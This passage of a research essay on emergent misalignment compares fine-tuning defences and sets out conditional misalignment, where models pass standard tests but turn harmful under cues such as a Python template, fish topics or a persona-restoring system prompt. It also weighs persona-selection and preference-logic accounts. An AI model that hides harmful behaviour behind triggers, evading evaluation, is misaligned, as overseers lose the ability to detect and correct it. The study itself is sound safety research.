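For a refined version of interleaving, the researchers chose good answers to which misaligned models assigned a much lower probability than an aligned model did, and left out refusals. The table shows their results for the 7B model, averaged over the four datasets, with 5 per cent extra data for interleaving. All figures are percentages of answers.

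| Method | Misaligned on broad questions | Misaligned on the training subject | Incoherent on broad questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Fine-tuning without a defence | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| Feature-distance penalty | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| Preventive steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
| Interleaving, random answers | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
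| Interleaving, selected answers | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |

The KL penalty removed more than nine-tenths of the broad misalignment, but also almost half of the narrow behaviour. This would be expected, since the penalty applies to the training prompts. Selected good answers came much closer to a local update because they left the narrow behaviour intact.

In the two-weight example, adding the bored user's message to the training data, with a required change of zero, changes the smallest update from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0). This suggests that good answers help in the same way, by adding terms to the loss for prompts outside the narrow task.

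Interleaving was less reliable in the larger model. When Kaczér and colleagues mixed in the original 32B model's own answers to ordinary prompts, the version trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to the broad questions and kept all of its narrow behaviour. After medical training, broad misalignment was 35.4 per cent without a defence, 11.4 per cent with the same method, and 7.9 per cent with the selected answers.

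A defence also has to let models learn harmless tasks. Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic exercise in which the usual operators swap meanings. Models reached between 30 and 38 per cent accuracy with ordinary fine-tuning, but at most 1 per cent with the KL penalty. The likely reason is that the penalty depends on how improbable the new answer was, whether or not it is harmful. Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to 86 per cent produces a divergence of about 11.5, roughly seven times as much as raising it from 10 per cent to 86 per cent.

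On a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, the KL penalty did no damage. The model started at zero and reached 44.6 per cent with the penalty and 41.6 per cent without it. Preventive steering did the most harm in reinforcement learning on school mathematics, where strong steering lowered accuracy from 66 to 38 per cent. Accuracy rose to 91 per cent without a defence and to 88 per cent with the KL penalty.

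Most of these results, including all those in the table, come from single training runs, so small differences between methods may be due to chance. The researchers also tuned the strength of each method, and a different setting would change the trade-off between limiting broad misalignment and learning the narrow task.

Developers can also limit an update by stopping training early. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, twice each. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both runs. For each of the seven runs that produced misalignment, the researchers looked for the last saved version that was not significantly more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. These versions had learned 93 per cent of the narrow task on average, and at least 90 per cent in five of the seven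 runs. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, that version came after only 8 of 40 steps.

This is more encouraging than Betley and colleagues' test on a smaller Qwen coding model, where stopping before misalignment appeared would have lost much of the coding behaviour. It is compatible with the work of Zhang and colleagues, who looked for better alignment at an equally low training loss, because a model whose training stops early has usually not reached that loss. "Not significantly worse" is also a weaker finding than "unchanged", especially when researchers use it to select a version. With adversarial prompts, the early version of DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as its secure-code counterpart, but the early version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

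### Conditional misalignment

A model can also pass the standard tests because its misalignment now depends on a cue. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment and found it after several methods that had seemed to work. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with helpful, harmless and honest chat answers. They then asked the eight standard questions both on their own and with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string.

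| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o with the coding prompt | GPT-4.1 with the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% misaligned | 31.2% misaligned |
| 90% | 25.0% misaligned | 43.3% misaligned |

Without the coding prompt, misalignment stayed below 0.4 per cent in GPT-4o and 2.1 per cent in GPT-4.1, even when 90 per cent of the training mixture was insecure code. So a small amount of good data was enough to make the models appear aligned on the standard test. But with the coding prompt, cutting the share of insecure code from 90 to 20 per cent barely lowered GPT-4o's misalignment rate.

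Retraining on good data worked better. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 good chat answers. Misalignment fell almost to zero on the plain questions and to 0.41 per cent with the coding prompt. The rate with the prompt is still low, though about ten times the rate without it, and the misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions.

The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on recipes that were poisonous if they contained fish and harmless otherwise. A version of GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20 per cent poisonous recipes gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned.

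Something similar happens in the two-weight model. With the bored user's message in the training data, the update is (1, 0), and the score of (0, 1) doesn't move. If the same message arrives in a Python template, the template adds some programming content, and the input becomes (0.5, 1). Its score then moves by 0.5, compared with 0.75 if the message hadn't been in the training data. The good data therefore reduces the side effect when the template is present, but eliminates it only when the template is absent. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that harmful answers are most common on prompts that resemble the training data.

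Whether such an update is local depends on the trigger. It is not local with the visible trigger, "the answer contains insecure code", or with the trigger "the prompt resembles the training data". Any fact about a prompt is the same for all answers to it, so a local update with the second trigger would not change those answers' relative probabilities.

The trigger would have to combine the two, as in "the prompt resembles the training data, and the answer is what a malicious author would give". An upgrade for that proposition can change the answers to the bored user inside a Python template without changing them anywhere else. That update would be perfectly local, but a developer who tested only plain questions would miss the failure. A local change stays within some boundary, but the developer may not know where the boundary is, and the behaviour inside it can be as bad as before. Dubiński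 and colleagues stress that, when the cue is present, the misbehaviour again covers many subjects, including harmful advice, extreme views and deception.

In practice, it can also be hard to describe which prompts will bring out a trained behaviour and which won't. Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation prompting on data that normally teaches GPT-4.1 to adopt a Hitler persona when a prompt contains a particular formatting instruction. During training they added the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When later given the formatting instruction without the system prompt, the models almost never called themselves Hitler, compared with 31 per cent of the time for models trained without inoculation. With the system prompt restored, they did so nearly every time. The persona also returned at substantial rates with the system prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters",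 which a developer would be unlikely to identify as a trigger because it asks for the opposite of the training prompt.

As in the forgetting experiments, training a model on its own answers reduced the side effect, but in this test some misalignment remained. After training on deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers under the training prompt 21.6 per cent of the time if another model had written the wrong answers, and 11.6 per cent if it had written them itself. The version trained on its own answers showed no misalignment under related but different prompts.

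Dubiński and colleagues point out that interleaving, the most successful defence Kaczér and colleagues tested, is a form of data mixing and may therefore hide misalignment in the same way. Kaczér and colleagues asked each broad question in three formats, but an average over formats can conceal a failure in one. Neither group tested whether conditional misalignment remains after training with a KL penalty.

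A failure can also stay within the subject of the training data. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that training on aligned examples made four models more misaligned on the subject of those examples, but mostly had little effect on other subjects. In Llama-3.2-3B, misalignment on privacy reached 31.2 per cent after training on aligned privacy examples. The largest spillover between subjects was in the same model, where training on safety examples raised misalignment on privacy to 13 per cent. A general alignment test could easily miss a change that is mostly limited to one subject.

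An average KL divergence can also hide a change that occurs only on prompts containing a particular cue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one prompt in a thousand contains the cue, and that on those prompts the share of harmful replies rises from 1 to 20 per cent. The divergence for that shift is 0.429 on those prompts, but 0.0004 when averaged over all prompts. To make the change visible, a developer would have to give prompts with the cue more weight, which requires knowing the cue.

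## Minimal change in reasons, priorities or inferred character

An update that reverses a model's preferences between thousands of pairs of answers may have changed only one of the reasons behind them. If the model's advice on code, medicine and money all depended on how much weight it gave to the user's safety, changing that weight would alter its advice on all three. The update would be small if measured by the number of reasons changed, even though it changed many answers.

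### Ranking by an ordered list of properties

Georg Henrik von Wright, a founder of preference logic, distinguished preferences held for a reason from those based only on liking. In his example, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025), one person prefers claret to hock because it is better for her health, while another may just like the taste more.

To derive a whole ranking from such reasons, de Jongh and Liu (2006), in *Optimality, Belief and Preference*, borrowed a device from linguistics, an ordered list of properties. Their example is Alice, who is buying a house and cares about cost, quality and neighbourhood, strictly in that order. She goes down the list to the first property that only one of two houses has, and prefers the house that has it. If both houses are within her budget and both are badly built, the neighbourhood decides. For a list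 C₁ ≫ C₂ ≫ … ≫ Cₙ, the rule is:

x is better than y exactly when, for some k, x has Cₖ, y lacks it, and the two agree on every property before Cₖ.

Two options tie if they are equal on everything in the list. When Alice wins a million dollars, quality moves to the top of her list. She still cares about the same three things, but she now ranks every well-built house above every badly built one, whatever they cost.

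Liu (2010), in *Von Wright's "the logic of preference" revisited*, studies reasons for preference and changes in preference together, using models with one level for the reasons and another for the ranking they produce. Liu (2011), in *Preference from Priorities*, compares a change of priorities to a change of entrenchment in belief revision.

### One swap across three subjects

Suppose a model ranks answers by two properties, safety first and quickness second. An answer is safe if following it is unlikely to harm the user, and quick if it gets a result with little effort. The table shows what happens when the two priorities change places.

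| Subject | Safe but slow answer | Quick but unsafe answer | Better before | Better after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | check every input before using it | use the inputs unchecked | safe | quick |
| Medicine | see a doctor about the pain | double the dose of leftover painkillers | safe | quick |
| Finance | spread savings over many funds | put everything into one rising share | safe | quick |

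Swapping the priority of safety and speed is a single change, but it reverses a comparison in every subject where the two conflict. With a hundred such subjects, it would reverse at least a hundred comparisons.

de Jongh and Liu give a reduction axiom for swapping neighbouring priorities, which shows exactly what can change. Two answers change places only if they agree on everything higher in the list and each has one of the swapped properties without the other. An answer that is both safe and quick therefore stays at the top, and one that is neither stays at the bottom. Since answers that change places always differ in speed, the swap is local for the trigger "the answer is quick". It is not local for "the answer contains insecure code", because it reorders medical answers that contain no code.

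The swap also makes the risky prediction that the model will not start to favour harm that saves nobody any effort. But after training on insecure code, GPT-4o suggested that a bored user search the medicine cabinet for expired medicines, which is no quicker a cure for boredom than picking up a book. To explain that answer, a defender of the swap would have to add another property to the list, such as "the answer harms the user".

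An agent's preferences can also change while its list of priorities stays the same, if its beliefs change. In de Jongh and Liu's account, an agent with incomplete information compares options by what it believes about them. An agent that came to believe that unchecked inputs are harmless would switch to the unsafe code without changing its medical advice. Betley and colleagues expected a contained update like this, so the spread to other subjects counts against explaining the result as a simple mistake about code.

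Some upgrades of the ranking correspond to simple edits of the list of priorities. For example, adding a new property at the front has the same effect as a radical upgrade for that property. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preference Logic*, a suggestion corresponds to adding a proposition alongside the existing priorities instead of above them. But in *Priorities and Preferences*, Souza, Moreira and colleagues (2016) studied contraction and proved that some changes to a ranking match no general rule for editing the priorities, even though propositional dynamic logic can define those changes.

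### When a reason stops counting

A reason can drop out instead of moving down the list. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, base an agent's preferences on the properties that are "motivationally salient", which means roughly that they matter to the agent at the time. In Dietrich and List's *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013), a "weighing relation" compares different combinations of reasons. Let M be the set of salient properties and Sₓ the properties in M that x has. Then

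x is at least as good as y exactly when Sₓ ≥ S_y,

where ≥ is the weighing relation. A change of preference is a change in M, while the weighing relation stays fixed.

For the model in the example, suppose the weighing relation ranks "safe and quick" first, then "safe", then "quick", then neither. If safety stops being salient, a safe but slow answer has no salient property left, so the quick but unsafe answer ranks above it. This reverses the same three comparisons as the swap did.

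The two accounts make different predictions when a safe and an unsafe answer are equally quick. If the model has swapped its priorities and now ranks speed above safety, it still prefers the safe answer. If it no longer considers safety, the two answers tie and it should sometimes give the unsafe one. Researchers could test this with pairs of answers that differ only in safety. Both accounts only rank answers, though, so neither predicts how often the unsafe one appears.

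### Conditioning on a hidden variable

The philosopher Richard Bradley modelled preference change on the way a Bayesian agent changes its beliefs. He built on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which an option's value is the probability-weighted average of its values in different circumstances. Suppose a trip is worth 10 in sunshine and −5 in rain, and a day at home is worth 4 in either. With an 80 per cent chance of sunshine, the trip is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, so the agent prefers the trip. With a 50 per cent chance, the trip is worth 2.5, so the agent prefers to stay at home, though it would still prefer the trip if it knew the day would be sunny. Bradley requires such conditional preferences to stay fixed in belief-driven changes of this kind.

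Jeffrey's rule, which gave the probability of Arthur's occupation from that of his school, applies the same idea to probabilities. Let z be a hidden variable, such as the persona behind an answer x. If the probabilities of z change from P(z) to P′(z), the new probability of x is

P′(x) = Σ P(x | z) P′(z),

summed over the values of z. The rule assumes rigidity, the condition that P(x | z) stays the same. Each persona goes on answering as it did before, and only the chance of getting each persona changes.

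Jeffrey's rule gives z its new probabilities with the smallest possible KL divergence from the old joint distribution of z and x. This is because any change in how a persona answers would add to the divergence without helping to meet the requirement, which is also true when a developer fixes only the share of insecure answers.

### An illustrative persona calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a model's answers come from either an ordinary assistant persona, which is never hostile, or a malicious persona, which gives hostile answers 40 per cent of the time. The malicious persona initially has a probability of 0.001, so 0.04 per cent of all answers are hostile.

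Now the model learns from examples of insecure code that nobody asked for. Each example is four times as likely to come from the malicious persona as from the ordinary one. This factor is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes's rule multiplies the odds by it once for each example. After five examples the odds are

(0.001 / 0.999) × 4⁵ ≈ 1.025,

which is a probability of about 0.51. The hostile rate is then 0.51 × 0.40, or about 20 per cent, on every subject that the persona affects.

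If a user asks for the same code to teach a class, both personas might be equally likely to supply it. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the odds stay the same however many examples there are. This agrees with the educational control's results on the standard test. It fits less well with Dubiński and colleagues' finding that models trained on the educational examples misbehave when a prompt contains cues from that training.

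In the example, the persona's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.51, a divergence of about 2.8. The rise in hostile answers has a divergence of about 1.1 on any one question. Under Jeffrey's rule, the change in the persona is never smaller than the change in answers to a single question. But the persona change is counted only once, while the change in answers is counted for every question and adds up to about 108 over a hundred of them. The update is therefore small if one measures the choice of persona, but large if one adds up the changes in answers to separate prompts.

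These numbers do not fit real fine-tuning well. Betley and colleagues used 6,000 examples, but with a likelihood ratio of 4, ten examples would make the malicious persona practically certain. For its probability to reach only 0.51 after 6,000 independent examples, the ratio would have to be about 1.001.

The hostile rate does not determine the persona's probability either. A rate of 20 per cent could occur because the malicious persona has a probability of 0.51 and gives hostile answers about 40 per cent of the time, or because it is certain and gives them 20 per cent of the time. Asking several questions in one conversation could separate the two cases, provided that one persona speaks throughout. In the first case, a hostile answer shows that the malicious persona is speaking, so the chance that the next answer is hostile rises to about 40 per cent. In the second, the chance stays at 20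 per cent.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, researchers at Anthropic, propose an empirical version of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). They argue that a language model learns to imitate many characters during pre-training, and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose replies users read.

In *the persona selection model*, pre-training produces a distribution over personas. Later training updates that distribution much as in the illustrative calculation, where each example is evidence about the Assistant's character. The result is still a distribution, so the Assistant need not be one consistent character, and the text of a conversation can shift the probabilities further.

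Like Nadaf's inference account, this one treats unrequested insecure code as evidence about character, specifically that the Assistant is malicious, subversive or sarcastic. Marks and colleagues explain why a request makes a difference by comparing training to praising a child. A child praised for bullying learns to be a bully, while a child praised for playing a bully in a school play learns to act.

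The inferred trait does not have to be moral. The post also describes a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying, for instance, that the United States had 38 states. In that case the inferred trait would be the period in which the speaker lives.

Marks and colleagues do not claim that personas explain everything an assistant does. They consider the stricter view that fine-tuning roughly amounts to conditioning the original model on the training examples, and judge it somewhat too strong. One reason is an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a prompt where a user says that a coin flip will decide the next task. Heads means a calculation about dice, and tails means a script for poisoning a city's water. The user's message breaks off just before the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88 per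 cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 versions of the prompt, the model before post-training typically gave both outcomes about the same probability.

If training had changed only which character speaks as the Assistant, it should not have changed the model's predictions about a coin in the user's message. Marks and colleagues mention several possible explanations for this change, including that the Assistant's traits may leak into everything the model writes, or that the network may have acquired preferences of its own. Either would mean that training changed more than the choice of the Assistant's persona.

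### Whether the personas stay the same

Rigidity requires each persona to answer as it did before training. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (May 2026) comes close to testing this because its prompts named the persona. The researchers suspected that harmful training also damages a model's ability to distinguish characters and keep each one consistent. They called this damage persona-model collapse.

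The researchers compared the original, secure-code and insecure-code versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. Each version played 100 characters, such as a senior tour guide who specialises in Himalayan flora, and rated 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5. It rated every statement ten times for each character at a low temperature, which gave about 30,000 ratings per version.

| Measure | After secure code | After insecure code |
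|---|---|---|
| Average KL divergence from original ratings, all four models | 0.57 bits | 2.03 bits |
| Average loss of consistency between repeated ratings, all four models | 60% | 75% |
| GPT-4o's ratings at either end of the scale (19% originally) | 48% | 73% |
| Cases where GPT-4o's repeated ratings differed by four points or more (none originally) | 2 of 3,000 | 109 of 3,000 |

One bit is about 0.69 in the units used above. Consistency here is one divided by the average standard deviation of repeated ratings, so a 75 per cent loss means the ratings varied about four times as much.

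The tour guide and the other characters answered differently from before, so rigidity fails if naming a character is enough to fix the persona. But much of the consistency was also lost after training on secure code, so only the remaining loss could be specific to harmful data. The term "collapse" can also mislead. The answers became more extreme, which moved the characters' average ratings 70 per cent further apart across the four models.

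General loss of ability is an unlikely explanation. None of the four models did detectably worse on a knowledge test after training on insecure code, and all three versions of GPT-4o looked up numbers in a table correctly 300 times out of 300. The pattern in GPT-4o also recurred on a personality questionnaire, where extreme ratings rose from 30 to 60 per cent after training on insecure code but fell slightly after training on secure code. Training on bad medical, financial or sports advice had weaker effects on two Qwen models. Differences between characters grew by only 4 to 16 per cent, and several increases were small compared with their margins of error.

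The researchers also looked for a change inside one of the Qwen models. They recorded its activations for 1,000 character descriptions and calculated the participation ratio,

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance of the activations along direction i. If the characters vary equally along ten directions, the ratio is 10, and if they vary along only one, it is 1. Shifting all the characters by the same amount leaves it unchanged. In the final layer, the ratio was 10.5 per cent lower after training on insecure code than in the original, a loss about 7 percentage points greater than after secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, the extra loss was only half a percentage point. This is modest evidence, especially as it comes from one training run for each dataset. Even secure code had cut this model's coherence score from 99 to 46, so fine-tuning had damaged it whatever the code was like.

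A defender of rigidity can reply that naming a character does not determine which actor plays it. Marks and colleagues discuss the possibility of an actor behind the Assistant. If a malicious actor sometimes replaced the usual one in the role of the tour guide, the guide's answers could become more extreme and less consistent even though neither actor had changed.

A defender who gives this reply must accept that the newcomer produces most of the answers. GPT-4o's ratings between 1 and 4 fell from 81 to 27 per cent of the total, a third of their former share. An unchanged original actor would still give such ratings 81 per cent of the time, so it can account for at most a third of the answers after training, and the newcomer must account for at least two-thirds. By the same reasoning, a newcomer must account for at least a third of the answers after training on secure code, even though secure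 code is no evidence of a malicious character.

In another comparison, the researchers asked three of the original models to play eight toxic characters, including a vengeful prison guard and a cult lieutenant. In these roles, the models scored low on care and fairness. The corresponding insecure-code models, answering without a role, still scored high on both, and their scores for other moral values tended to rise. If they had become mixtures of the original assistant and these characters, their care and fairness scores should have fallen. The researchers accept that a darker persona may also have become more likely, but selecting one of these eight characters does not explain the scores.

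### Choosing the hidden variable afterwards

Some hidden variable will fit any result, which is a problem for a defender who says that the eight characters were the wrong ones and proposes a ninth.

de Jongh and Liu prove something similar for priorities in the course of showing that their axioms are complete. Given a ranking d₁ > d₂ > … > dₙ, they invent one property for each item, true of that item alone, and list the properties in the same order. The list reproduces the ranking exactly. Any two rankings therefore differ only by a change of priorities, even if one is the reverse of the other. But few people would accept "being answer number 17" as a reason.

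The same trick works for personas. Let P be the original model's distribution over a finite set of possible answers, each with some positive probability, and let P′ be the fine-tuned model's distribution. Choose ε small enough that εP′(x) is never greater than P(x). Then

P(x) = εP′(x) + (1 − ε)R(x),

where R is the distribution that makes up the difference. On this description, the original model already contained a persona that behaves exactly like the fine-tuned model. It had probability ε, and training made it certain. Rigidity holds perfectly, and the update is KL-minimal given the new persona probabilities.

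Suppose the share of harmful replies to the bored user rises from 1 to 20 per cent. This change can be described using two personas, one that gives harmful replies 20 per cent of the time and one that never does. Training raises the probability of the harmful persona from ε = 0.05 to 1. The same construction would work just as well for an unrelated change, such as learning to answer everything in limericks.

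So the claim that training preserved the behaviour of some set of personas rules nothing out. Different bad datasets produce different kinds of misbehaviour, and a defender who can invent a new persona for each dataset will never meet a counterexample. A redescribed trigger has the same problem. Limiting the size of the hidden change would help a little. In this construction that size is ln(1/ε), which grows as the new behaviour becomes less probable under the original model.

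Even with sensible personas, the answers may not show whether rigidity holds. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn a version of Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. The user might get the same answer either way, but rigidity fails only in the first case, because switching to Bob leaves both personas unchanged.

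### Fixing the variable before training

The proposal becomes testable if researchers fix the set of personas before fine-tuning. They could prompt the original model to play each persona and record its answers to test questions to estimate P(x | z). They could also measure how probable the training examples are under each persona's prompt. If insecure code were no more probable under the malicious persona than under the ordinary one, the theory would predict no broad misalignment, and finding any would count against it.

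After training, the researchers would estimate the new persona probabilities from half of the test questions and use them to predict the answers to the other half. With only two personas, one number would have to fit every subject. Rigidity also determines which comparisons can move:

- Two answers that only the malicious persona gives must keep their relative probability.
- An answer that both personas give equally often must keep its old probability.
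- In the illustrative calculation, no answer can become more than about 506 times as probable as before, or fall below about half its old probability.

Changing a prompt may change how likely each persona is, so the researchers would also have to specify in advance which prompts should have this effect. Otherwise a defender could adjust the probabilities separately for every question and fit almost any result.

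Some existing experiments meet part of this standard. Nadaf identified a persona subspace before fine-tuning on bad data, but did not use it to predict the rates of particular answers from fixed personas. The comparison with eight toxic characters measured the personas in the original models, and the scores did not match.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes a more direct intervention. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful data while using an extra loss term to keep its role-played answers close to the original model's. They would then test characters and questions the term had not covered. If those answers also stayed the same but the Assistant still became broadly misaligned, a shift between existing personas could be enough to explain the change. If the misalignment disappeared, damage to the personas might be part of the cause, but the researchers would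 have to check that the extra term had not also kept the model from learning the narrow task.
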